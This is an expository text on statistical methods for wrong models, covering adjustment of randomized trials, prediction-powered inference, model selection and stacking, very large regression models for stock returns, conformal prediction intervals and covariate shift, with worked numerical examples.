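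In a simulation designed to be hard for regression, 1,000 subjects had outcomes that curved upwards with the baseline variable under A and mostly downwards under B. Lin repeated the random assignment 40,000 times for each way of dividing the subjects. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate.

| Share assigned to A | 75% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.142 |
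| Usual adjustment | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| With interaction | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.099 |

The biases were at most 0.006. With 60% of patients in arm A, the interaction gains no precision because the two arms' adjustments cancel. The slopes were 1.06 under A and −0.73 under B, and the formula weights each slope by the share of patients in the other arm, which gives 0.4 × 1.06 − 0.6 × 0.73, or about zero.

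Lin also proved that in large trials the sandwich standard error is either right or too large. The adjusted estimate converges to the average treatment effect even if the regression is wrong, so Freedman's 2006 objection that the sandwich gives the variance of an estimate of the wrong quantity does not apply here. When a trial's arms are small, the sandwich still has the weaknesses described earlier.

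In practice, the most common reason for a small gain in precision is that the baseline variables predict the outcome poorly. Lin reanalysed a trial of financial incentives for male students at a Canadian university, with 58 men in one group and 99 in the other. Adjusting for high-school grades reduced the standard error of the effect on first-year grades only from 0.158 to 0.146. Peter Schochet reviewed eight social experiments and found that baseline variables explained more than 30% of the variance only when the outcome was a standardised test score or Medicaid costs and an earlier measurement of it was available.

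*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) still recommends caution and prefers methods that rely on the randomisation alone. Lin agrees with Freedman that researchers should report the plain averages first. Lin thinks the best arguments for an unadjusted estimate are transparency and the danger that researchers will try many adjustments and report the one they like. The proof covers a regression chosen in advance, so it doesn't remove this danger.

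### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took up these results in its non-binding advice to drug companies, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023). The FDA accepts an unadjusted analysis, but notes that adjusting for variables that predict the outcome generally gives narrower confidence intervals. It accepts linear adjustment even when the linear model is misspecified, and advises companies to fix the details before anyone sees the results by treatment group. It accepts the usual standard errors in a trial with two equal arms, and suggests considering robust ones in other designs.

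Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, need more care. Analysts usually fit a logistic regression, whose treatment coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which half the patients carry a biomarker.

| Patients | Success on drug | Success on placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
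| With the biomarker | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 |
| Without it | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| All | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 |

The odds ratio is 8.0 in both subgroups and 4.8 overall, although the arms are perfectly balanced, because odds ratios don't average the way differences do. The difference in success rates is 46.7 points in one subgroup, 21.0 in the other and 33.8 overall, which is their average. So adding the biomarker to a logistic regression changes the quantity that the coefficient estimates, even when the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the coefficient can be hard to interpret. Freedman made the general point in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (2008).

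The FDA's solution is to use the logistic model only for making predictions:

1. Fit the model to the treatment and the baseline variables.
2. Predict every patient's chance of success on the drug, including the patients who got the placebo, and average the predictions.
3. Do the same for the placebo.
4. Compare the two averages, as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

Suppose that by chance 60% of the drug arm and 40% of an equally large placebo arm have the biomarker, and the success rates are those in the table. The raw success rates are 58.0% for the drug and 15.7% for placebo, a difference of 42.3 points. Averaging the predictions over all patients gives the correct rates, 52.5% and 18.7%.

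The logistic model is correct in that example, but the method doesn't need it to be. Maximum likelihood makes the residuals of a logistic regression add up to zero within each arm, so the average prediction for the patients who took the drug equals their actual success rate even if the model is wrong. Averaging the predictions over all the patients changes this figure only because the arms differ by chance in their baseline variables, and that difference disappears as the trial grows. The estimate therefore approaches the true effect in large trials, but the adjustment isn't guaranteed to make it more precise. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) places Lin's estimator in a general family that also allows other kinds of nonlinear adjustment.

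### Regressor values without responses

Sometimes a researcher knows the regressors for many cases but the response for only a few, because the response is expensive to collect. Machine learning researchers call cases with a known response *labelled*. Statisticians long thought the unlabelled cases were useless for a regression. Roderick Little wrote in 1992 that, if the responses are missing at random, the unlabelled cases contribute no information about the regression of Y on X.

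That is true if the line is correct, but Azriel, Brown and colleagues, including Buja and Berk, showed in *Semi-Supervised linear regression* (2016) that it is generally false when the line is wrong. In our example where Y = X² and X is uniform from 0 to 1, a sample of two cases at 0.5 and 0.9 gives a slope of 1.4, although the population slope is 1. If thousands of unlabelled cases show that X averages 0.5, the analyst can see that the two labelled cases lie too far to the right, where the curve is steep.

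To make this correction without estimating the curve, Azriel and his coauthors turn the slope into an average. With D = X − E[X] as before, the population slope is the mean of

W = DY/Var(X).

The analyst can then treat W like the leaf's area, and D and D² like its weight, because the unlabelled cases give the population averages of D and D². The analyst regresses W on D and D² − Var(X) and takes the intercept as the estimated slope. The table gives large-sample standard errors for the slope in our example with 100 labelled cases, with and without added noise.

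| Information about X | Y = X² exactly | Y = X² plus noise of SD 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled cases only | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| 900 unlabelled cases as well | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Distribution of X fully known | 0.023 | 0.041 |

In large samples the method is never less precise than least squares. The gain is zero if the conditional mean is a straight line, or if the nonlinearity is uncorrelated with both X² and X³. *Semi-supervised linear regression* (2023) adds that methods of this kind gain more the further the linear model is from the truth. The unlabelled cases must come from the same population as the labelled ones. The method needs modification when there are many regressors, and *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (2026) offers a version for that setting.

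Abhishek Chakrabortty and Tianxi Cai proposed a more ambitious method. It estimates the curve from the labelled cases, uses it to fill in the missing responses and fits the line to those. If the estimated curve is accurate, this method is more precise, and in the noise-free example it would remove almost all the uncertainty. Azriel and his coauthors expect their method to do better when the curve is complicated and the labelled sample is not very large.

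### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers often have a good predictive model already, trained by somebody else on other data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use such a model to fill in the missing responses, and make no assumption about how it works or how accurate it is. To estimate an average, they take the mean prediction over a large unlabelled sample and subtract the model's mean error on a small labelled one:

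estimate = mean of f(X) over N unlabelled cases − mean of [f(X) − Y] over n labelled cases.

Here f(X) is the prediction. The two samples are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N.

Suppose the outcome has variance 1, the predictions have variance 0.8 and the errors have variance 0.2, with 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases. The variance of the estimate is 0.2/100 + 0.8/10,000 = 0.0021. Using the labelled cases alone would give a variance of 1/100 = 0.0100, and it would take about 480 labelled cases to match the lower variance without predictions.

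A constant bias in the predictions doesn't affect the corrected estimate. If every prediction is too high by 0.5, the mean prediction and the measured mean error both rise by 0.5, and the two shifts cancel. An analyst who skipped the correction would report an estimate that is wrong by 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.009. In all the applications that Angelopoulos and coauthors tried, the interval based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

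They also counted how many labelled cases each method needed to reject a false hypothesis with high probability.

| Quantity estimated | With predictions | Labelled cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Link between protein disorder and chemical modification | 316 | 799 |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Median gene expression in yeast | 764 | 900 |
| Share of Amazon forest lost | 21 | 35 |
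| Link between income and private health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Link between age and income | 177 | 282 |

The savings range from 15% to 60%. In most of these tests the researchers split fully labelled data at random, which guaranteed that the two samples came from the same population. A scientist with real unlabelled data has to ensure this or argue that it holds.

The method also works for regression slopes. The analyst fits a line to the predictions in the unlabelled sample, subtracts the slope of the prediction errors in the labelled sample, and uses sandwich variances for both slopes. The target is the population least-squares slope, so the line and the predictive model can both be wrong.

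### Weak predictions

The original method can lose precision when the predictions are poor. If each prediction equals the outcome plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, the error variance is 4. With the same sample sizes, the estimate then has a variance of 0.0405, four times that of the estimate from the labelled cases alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the predictions a weight λ:

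labelled mean of Y + λ × (unlabelled mean of f − labelled mean of f).

This is the leaf formula again, with predictions in place of weights, and as before the bracket averages zero, so a fixed λ adds no bias. For an average, the best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, f)/[(1 + n/N) Var(f)],

which the analyst estimates from the data. For the noisy predictions it is about 0.2, and the variance falls to 0.0080, which is 20% better than using no predictions. In general the proportional reduction in variance is r²/(1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between prediction and outcome. In large samples the weighted estimate is essentially never worse than the labelled cases alone. With few labelled cases the estimated weight is itself noisy, and the theorem gives no such assurance.

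Most of this is old statistics applied to predictions from a new source. Survey statisticians know the unweighted formula as the difference estimator, and *Another look at inference after prediction* (2024) connects the recent methods to earlier work on missing data and to classic results in economics. Recent work uses the idea to evaluate AI systems, where the expensive label is often a human judgement. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the weighted estimator to combine automatic scores with a few human scores, and *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen et al., 2026) combines several predictive models that differ in cost.

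The formula for the reduction implies that the variance does not fall if the predictions are uncorrelated with the outcome, and falls less if unlabelled cases are scarce. In the main example, cutting the unlabelled sample from 10,000 to 100 cases lowers the reduction in variance from 79% to 40%.

Other failures make the estimate itself wrong. If the labelled cases come from one hospital, where the model predicts 0.5 too high, and the unlabelled cases come from hospitals where it is accurate, the correction introduces an error of 0.5. Choosing at random which cases to label prevents this. The standard method also assumes that the model was not trained on the labelled cases. A model that had memorised them would make no errors there, so the correction would be zero, and the analyst would report the uncorrected predictions with a very small standard error.

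## Choosing and combining wrong models for prediction

Prediction-powered inference starts with an existing predictive model. Whoever built it probably had several candidates, all of them wrong, and had to choose one or combine them. The candidate nearest the truth is not always the best choice, and a model known to be false can even predict better than the true one.

### Three sources of error

Suppose we fit a least-squares regression with k coefficients to n cases and use it to predict a new case. The average squared error has three parts:

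error = noise variance + approximation error + estimation error.

No model can remove the noise. The approximation error is the average squared gap between the conditional mean and the best member of the working model, which is 1/180 for the straight line fitted to Y = X². The estimation error comes from fitting the model to only a sample. Hansen shows that it is σ²k/n if the noise has constant variance σ². Adding regressors reduces the approximation error and increases the estimation error.

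Let the truth be Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ plus noise, where the two regressors are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. There is no intercept. The true model has no approximation error and an estimation error of 2σ²/n. If we drop X₂, the approximation error is β₂² and the estimation error falls to σ²/n. The false model therefore predicts better when

β₂² < σ²/n,

which means when the true coefficient is smaller than its own standard error. With a noise variance of 1, 50 cases and β₂ = 0.1, the excess over the noise is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 for the false model and 0.04 for the true one. The two tie at 100 cases, and beyond that the true model is better.

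This gain is tiny next to a noise variance of 1, but it grows with the number of weak regressors omitted. With 20 weak regressors like X₂, the false model that omits them all has an excess error of 0.22, compared with 0.42 for the true model.

The same arithmetic applies to the curve. A parabola has one more coefficient than a line, so the line predicts better when σ²/n is above 1/180. If the noise variance is 1, the line is better with fewer than 180 cases. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the parabola is better at any sample size large enough to fit it.

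In 2007, Wu, Harris and McAuley worked out the general condition under which leaving regressors out of a linear model improves prediction, and Galit Shmueli discussed it in a 2010 article, *To Explain or to Predict?*. Leaving regressors out helps when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted coefficients are small or the omitted regressors vary little. It also helps when the regressors are strongly correlated. If X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.7, X₁ can stand in for part of X₂, and the false model in our example predicts better up to about 196 cases instead of 100. This requires the correlation to be the same among the new cases.

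### Choosing when every candidate is wrong

An analyst who doesn't know β₂ has to choose a model from the data. A model's fit to the sample tends to overstate how well it will predict new data, because the analyst picked the parameters to suit that sample. The Poisson model for the doctor's visits shows by how much.

When the estimate λ̂ is close to the pseudo-true value 4, the sample's log-likelihood is higher at λ̂ than at 4 by about (n/8)(λ̂ − 4)². The variance of λ̂ is 12/n, so this gap averages about 12/8 = 1.5. On a new sample of the same size, the log-likelihood is lower at λ̂ than at 4, also by about 1.5 on average. The log-likelihood at λ̂ is therefore about 3 higher on the original sample than on a new one, on average.

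In general the overstatement is B/(−A), the ratio of the two ingredients of the sandwich formula. If the model is correct, this ratio is 1 for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is based on this assumption, and subtracts the number of parameters from the log-likelihood (it then multiplies by −2, which doesn't affect the ranking). In 1976 Kei Takeuchi proposed estimating the ratio from the data instead, which gives a penalty of about 3 here.

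Suppose the analyst is deciding whether to fit separate Poisson rates for men and women, who in fact have the same distribution of visits. Separate rates always raise the maximised log-likelihood. With AIC's extra penalty of 1, the analyst chooses separate rates about 41% of the time. With Takeuchi's extra penalty of 3, the analyst chooses them about 16% of the time, the same as with AIC if the Poisson model were right. Hansen remarks that Takeuchi's criterion doesn't seem to be widely appreciated or used.

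Cross-validation gives nearly the same result as Takeuchi's criterion without a formula for the penalty. The analyst leaves out one case, fits the model to the others, predicts the missing case, and repeats this for every case. Linear regression requires no refitting, because the error for an omitted case is e/(1 − h), where e is the case's ordinary residual and h is its leverage. The HC3 standard error uses the same quantity. Hansen shows that, for linear regression, Takeuchi's criterion is approximately the sum of the squared errors for the omitted cases.

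Selection of this kind has its strongest guarantee when no candidate is correct. Ker-Chau Li proved in 1987 that under certain conditions the error of the selected regression, divided by the error of the best candidate, converges to 1. One condition is that n times the smallest error grows without limit, which rules out a correct candidate of fixed size. With a correct candidate, the best error shrinks as fast as 1/n, and occasionally selecting a useless regressor raises the error by a proportion that doesn't shrink to zero. When every candidate is wrong, the best error shrinks more slowly, so the error added by a useless regressor becomes negligible in comparison. Donald Andrews later showed that cross-validation keeps this guarantee when the error variances are unequal, but AIC-type penalties don't.

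### Averaging and stacking

An analyst can combine the candidate models' predictions instead of choosing one model. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by the model's posterior probability. In a large sample, nearly all the weight usually goes to the model with the smallest divergence from the true distribution, just as the posterior within one model concentrates around the pseudo-true value.

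Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One candidate model puts the chance of heads at 20% and the other at 80%. Each head multiplies the odds for the second model by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 30 heads in 50 tosses the odds are about a million to one, so Bayesian averaging predicts heads with a probability of almost 80%. Its average log penalty is 0.78, while predicting 50% every time, without using any data, has a penalty of 0.69.

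A mixture of one third of the first candidate and two thirds of the second gives exactly 60%, and a penalty of 0.67. *Stacking* is a way to find such weights. For each case, the analyst fits each candidate to the other cases and uses it to predict the one left out, then chooses the weights that give the combined predictions the best total score. With 30 heads in 50 tosses, those weights are one third and two thirds.

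Statisticians first used stacking for point predictions. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole distributions and any proper scoring rule. Refitting every model once per case would be slow, so they approximate the leave-one-out predictions by reweighting the results of one fit of each model. They recommend stacking over Bayesian averaging after comparing it with several alternatives on simulated and real data. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) cites evidence that stacking can be more robust, possibly because it sets the weights by cross-validation. It also reports that predictions may improve if the weights need not add to 1.

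Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, points out that stacking can't always recover the true distribution. Suppose visits to the doctor for chronic and acute illness are independent Poisson counts with means of 1 and 3, and each candidate model describes one kind of visit. Total visits have a mean of 4, but no weighted average of the two candidates has a mean above 3. The analyst needs to add the two counts instead of averaging their distributions.

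Climate scientists already combine models that contradict one another. In a Santa Fe Institute article, the researcher Marina Dubova says they do so because each model captures some aspect of the world.

### When Bayesian regression overfits

With many candidates, Bayesian averaging can do worse than settle on the closest one. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this in simulations of ordinary linear regression. (A shorter, revised version of their paper appeared in a journal in 2017.)

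The candidates were normal linear models with standard priors that used the first 0, 1, 2, ..., 50 regressors. In the correct-model experiment, the response was 0.1 times the sum of the first four regressors, plus normal noise with variance 1/40. In the wrong-model experiment, each case began with the toss of a fair coin. On heads, the regressors and the response were all exactly zero. On tails, the case was generated as in the correct-model experiment, but with a noise variance of 1/20. The model with four regressors still gave the right conditional mean, and the average noise variance was still 1/40, so only the assumption of constant variance was wrong.

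In averages over 30 runs, standard Bayes did very well in the correct-model experiment, but in the wrong-model experiment its squared error was about three times that of the best model for samples of up to 100. The posterior favoured models with far too many regressors and understated its own errors. Standard Bayes eventually recovered, but needed more data when there were 100 available regressors instead of 50. Choosing the number of regressors by AIC, the related criterion BIC or cross-validation also went badly, so the large-sample guarantees above were little help here.

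The zero cases lie exactly on the true line, so they pull the estimated noise variance down to 1/40, half its real value in the cases that carry information about the slopes. Chance patterns in those cases then look twice as strong as noise should produce, and extra regressors seem to explain them. In Takeuchi's terms, the penalty for each slope should be 2, not 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen stress a second reason. A Bayesian prediction averages over many fitted models, which agree where all the regressors are zero and disagree elsewhere. The averaged distribution is therefore narrow at zero and wide away from it, like the true distribution. It can have a better log score than any single candidate even when its mean is a poor prediction, and Bayesian updating rewards the log score. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is fine for somebody who cares only about that score.

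Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before combining it with the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, with η = 0 the data have no effect, and with η = 1/2 each case counts as half a case. (For the doctor's visits, η = 1/3 would give the posterior the width that the sandwich formula implies.) Their algorithm, Safe Bayes, chooses η as follows:

1. Take a grid of values of η from 1 downwards.
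2. For each η, go through the data in order. At each case, compute the posterior from the earlier cases.
3. Draw parameter values from this posterior, work out the log penalty of each for the new case, and average the penalties.
4. Add up these averages over the cases, and pick the η with the smallest total.

The order of operations in the third step matters because the usual Bayesian approach, which averages the predictions before taking the penalty, leaves η close to 1. It favors the same mixing that caused the problem.

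Safe Bayes came close to standard Bayes when the model was correct and did far better when it was wrong. It needed about twice as many cases to reach a given error in the wrong-model experiment as in the correct-model one, as expected when half the cases are uninformative. In a similar experiment with 100 cases and powers of a single variable as regressors, its learning rate was about 0.4.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and say that more study is needed on whether real data behave this way. An analyst who plotted the data would notice that half the cases are at a single point, and could solve the problem by fitting only the other half. The problem was smaller but still present when the easy cases were only close to zero, which is harder to spot.

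*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites several later methods in the same spirit, including a 2020 version of Safe Bayes for generalised linear models, which include logistic and Poisson regression. In another method, called coarsening, Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson assume only that the data are close to what the model would generate. In practice this means raising the likelihood to the power α/(α + n), so that n cases never count for more than α. In 2025 Yann McLatchie and coauthors proposed a posterior that depends on how well its averaged prediction performs. This posterior narrows to the true value if the model is right, but it can stay spread out however much data there is if the model is wrong. For the coin, it would settle on one third and two thirds, as stacking does.

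### The case for very large models

Box and Gwilym Jenkins advised analysts to use the smallest number of parameters that represents the data adequately. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) quotes that rule and rejects it, telling analysts who must approximate an unknown function to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of regressors.

Least squares can fit n cases perfectly once it has n coefficients, and its predictions are then usually terrible. With more regressors, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the standard choice is the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Adding regressors gives more sets to choose from, so that sum gets smaller. This works like a penalty on large coefficients, and the predictions improve again.

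Trevor Hastie, Andrea Montanari, Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani published formulas for this in 2022, including for a misspecified case in which the analyst sees only some of the relevant regressors. The omitted regressors then cause approximation error and also add to the noise. The table applies the formulas to 100 cases and 1,000 uncorrelated, equally important regressors, with a noise variance of 1. It shows excess errors, and "signal" means the variance of the conditional mean.

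| Regressors used | Signal 5 | Signal 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 1.19 |
| 200 | 9.5 | 1.17 |
| 500 | 5.4 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.20 |

With a strong signal, the largest model predicts best in the table, although it has ten coefficients for every case. With a weak signal, the error also falls as the model grows from 200 regressors to 1,000, but a forecast that ignores every regressor has a lower error than any of these models. An analyst who looked only at the last three rows could easily mistake the falling error for evidence that the model had found a useful pattern.

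*Ridge regression*, which adds an explicit penalty on squared coefficients, protects against this. The best penalty is heavier when the signal is weaker, and with that penalty the largest model does no worse than a model with no regressors.

### Predicting the stock market

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) applied this theory to share prices in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They proved that when the true function is unknown and every model is an approximation, the expected performance of a well-penalised model rises with the number of regressors. Among correctly specified models, small ones do best.

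They then predicted the monthly return of the American stock market from 1926 to 2020. They built up to 12,000 regressors by taking sines and cosines of random combinations of 15 standard predictors, and made each forecast using only the previous 12 months of data. An investor who put more money into the market when the forecast was higher would have had an annual Sharpe ratio about 0.47 higher than one who held the market, with a t-statistic near 3 for the improvement. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation.

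Most of the forecasts had larger squared errors than a forecast of zero. Kelly and colleagues reply that squared error is the wrong test for an investor, since a forecast that is ten times too big but always has the right sign would still make money. They are right, and this is another case where the best model depends on the score used to judge it.

The result surprised financial economists, because 12 noisy observations seem far too few to learn from. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) explains where the profits came from. When there are more regressors than cases, each forecast is a weighted sum of past responses, and the weights depend on how similar the regressors were then to their current values. Most of the 15 predictors change slowly, so the most recent months are the most similar and get the most weight. The weights also shrink when the predictors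 are volatile. The 12,000 regressors therefore reproduce the simple rule of buying after recent gains and holding less in volatile times.

Nagel tested this by adding an artificial component to the returns that made gains tend to reverse. The method still bought after gains, and lost money. In another test, Nagel removed most of the predictive information from the 15 variables but kept their slow movement and changing volatility, and the profits barely changed. Both tests suggest that the rule came from the design of the method and happened to suit the American market.

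Others reached similar conclusions. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that heavily penalised forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with the plain average of the past 12 months' returns. Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of large models disappears if one averages the forecasts over many random sets of regressors before measuring performance. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models creates a large one. This seems fair, though it also means that an investor could get the benefit by combining small models.

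In their longer response, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) say that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings, and distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same distinction against Kelly and Malamud in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. They added an intercept, centred the regressors and chose the penalty by cross-validation in each window. In 48% of months cross-validation picked the heaviest penalty available, and the typical forecast had an effective complexity of about 2.5 coefficients, counting the intercept.

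The investor's Sharpe ratio for 1931 to 2020 was 0.43 with that model, 0.45 with the unpenalised version, 0.43 with the average of the past 12 months and 0.51 from holding the market. Guo and colleagues also replaced the regressors in each window with a block from a randomly chosen period, which could have had no real connection to the returns, and repeated this 100 times. About two thirds of these runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the run with the real regressors.

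None of this refutes the theory in the 2024 article, because the theory assumes there is a signal to find. But the evidence from market returns does not show that the large model found one. Large models may do better on larger data sets. Models that price thousands of individual stocks can use variation across stocks as well as over time, and Nagel allows that a shorter history might then be enough. In that setting, *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) finds that performance improves as models grow, up to enormous sizes. A model that selects a few factors outperforms one that uses them all, but only with more than 1,000 candidate factors for each month of data.

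An analyst considering a very large model can use the critics' two checks. The first compares the model's errors on new cases with those of the simplest forecast available, such as a recent average. The second refits the model after replacing each case's regressors with those of another case. If the refitted model predicts just as well, the original regressors were not improving its predictions.

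## Prediction intervals and predictions for new populations

A model that predicts better than a simple benchmark can still give prediction intervals with the wrong coverage. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 4, a person has a 96% chance of visiting the doctor between one and eight times in a year. If the counts are negative binomial with mean 4 and variance 12, only 78% of people fall in that range, while 11% make no visits and 10% make nine or more. The sandwich formula doesn't fix this, because it corrects only the standard error of the estimated mean.

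A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the response of a new case with a stated probability. More data can make a confidence interval for a mean as narrow as we like, but a prediction interval must allow for the scatter of individual responses. Its coverage therefore depends on the variance and shape of that scatter, even when the formula for the mean is right.

Suppose a regression has the conditional mean exactly right, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 in half the population and 3 in the other half. The average noise variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The normal linear model assumes that everyone has the same variance, so with plenty of data its 95% interval extends 1.96 × √5 = 4.38 on each side of the prediction. This interval covers practically all outcomes in the half with less noise and 86% in the other half, or 93% overall.

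### Calibrating on held-out cases

An analyst can correct the overall coverage of prediction intervals by measuring the errors instead of deriving them from the model. Berk and colleagues keep the form of the textbook interval but replace the multiplier 1.96 with whatever value makes 95% of the observed cases fall inside their own intervals. Under mild conditions, coverage for new cases from the same population then approaches 95% as the sample grows, whether or not the model is right. When there are many regressors relative to the number of cases, they suggest choosing the multiplier by cross-validation.

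*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, has a guarantee that holds at any sample size. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, recommend a fast version called split conformal prediction:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Fit any model to the first half.
3. Use it to predict each of the m cases in the second half, and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
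4. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

Suppose m is 99, so k is 95. The fitting step used neither the 99 held-out cases nor the new one. If these 100 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the response. This argument doesn't rely on the model, so it holds however wrong the model is. If no errors tie, coverage exceeds 95% by at most 1/(m + 1).

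With fewer than 19 held-out cases, the method returns an infinite interval, because there are too few errors to estimate the size that only one error in twenty exceeds. The 95% coverage is an average over the held-out samples the analyst might have drawn. With 99 held-out cases, the interval's true coverage varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

Calibrated prediction intervals can cover 95% of new cases even if the model is bad, but they will be wide. When Y = X² and X is uniform from 0 to 1, the 95% interval around the least-squares line has a half-width of 0.142 in a large sample. The half-width is 0.569 if the analyst predicts the mean, 1/3, for everyone.

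### Coverage for particular cases

In the example with two noise levels, calibration increases the interval's half-width from 4.38 to 4.93 and restores 95% coverage overall. But the interval still covers nearly all cases in the low-noise half and only 90% in the high-noise half. Conformal prediction guarantees *marginal* coverage, the average over all new cases, but not *conditional* coverage, the coverage among cases with the same regressor values.

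The two can differ much more than this. For the line fitted to Y = X², the calibrated interval contains every response when X is between 0.025 and 0.975 and none outside that range, so at X = 0.99 the 95% interval is certain to miss. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

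Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that if X is continuous, any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length. This happens because no earlier case has exactly the same x as the new one. Without some assumption, such as that responses change smoothly with x, the data can't rule out a very different response at that point.

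Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A 99.5% interval meets it, because even if all the misses fell in one tenth of the population, they would be only 5% of that tenth. In the noise example, this interval has a half-width of 7.73. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution if the group can be any set of cases.

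Analysts can do better by defining the groups in advance. If they know who belongs to the noisy half, they can calibrate each half separately and get half-widths of 1.96 and 5.88. Coverage is 95% in both halves, and the average half-width falls from 4.93 to 3.92. Each group needs enough held-out cases, so this doesn't work for very fine divisions.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, describe an extension of this idea by Isaac Gibbs and coauthors that guarantees coverage for a finite list of groups, even if the groups overlap. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with models that assign labels. It forms the groups with an audit model, which scores how far to trust the original model on each case. Cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on that score give six partly overlapping groups. This protects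 against errors that the audit model can predict, but coverage can still differ between two kinds of case with the same score.

Lee and Ren control an average that penalises large miss rates more than small ones. In the noise example, the calibrated interval misses 0% of one half and 10% of the other, so the plain average is 5% but the root mean square is 7.1%. The half-width must rise to 5.42 to bring the root mean square down to 5%, and the interval then covers 93% of the noisy half. Lee and Ren's procedure applies this kind of control to a smoothed miss rate, which pools similar cases, and its guarantee is exact in finite samples.

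Lei and colleagues also offer a version of conformal prediction that models the scatter, so that intervals vary in length from case to case. The analyst divides each error by an estimate of the typical error at that case's regressor values, ranks these ratios to find a cutoff, and multiplies the cutoff by the estimate for a new case to get the half-width of its interval. If the estimates are right, the half-widths in the example are again 1.96 and 5.88. If they are wrong, overall coverage is still 95%, but the intervals will miss more than 5% of the time for some kinds of case. Analysts who care about particular cases therefore still have a reason to get the variance right.

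### Moving to a different population

So far the new cases have come from the same population as the old ones. Suppose instead that an analyst fits the line X − 1/6 to cases with X between 0 and 1 and uses it to predict new cases with X between 1 and 2, where Y is still X². The mean squared error rises from 1/180 to 241/180. At X = 2 the line predicts 1.83, but the response is 4. The calibrated 95% interval, whose half-width is 0.142, contains none of the new responses.

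A correct model also predicts less well outside the range of its data. If the mean were a straight line, with noise of constant variance σ², the estimation error would be 2σ²/n on the old range and 14σ²/n on the new one, seven times as large. But that error shrinks as n grows, whereas the 241/180 stays the same.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of change *covariate shift*. The distribution of the regressors changes, but the distribution of the response at each regressor value stays the same. When the relation is curved, the least-squares slope depends on where the regressors fall, so the best line for the old population is generally not the best for the new one.

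### Weighting the old cases

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed how to aim a wrong model at the new population using only the old responses. The analyst multiplies each case's log-likelihood by

w(x) = g_new(x)/g_old(x),

where g_old and g_new are the densities of the regressors in the two populations. Write L(x) for the average log-likelihood of cases at x. The weighted average over the old population adds up g_old(x) × w(x) × L(x), and g_old cancels, which leaves the sum of g_new(x) × L(x). This is the ordinary average over the new population. Maximising the weighted likelihood therefore leads, in large samples, to the member of the family that is closest to the truth in the new population.

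Suppose X is uniform from 0 to 1 in the old population and has density 2x on the same interval in the new one, so w(x) = 2x. Ordinary least squares gives the line X − 1/6, whose mean squared error in the new population is 1/180. Weighted least squares gives 1.2X − 0.3, whose error there is 1/300, or 40% lower.

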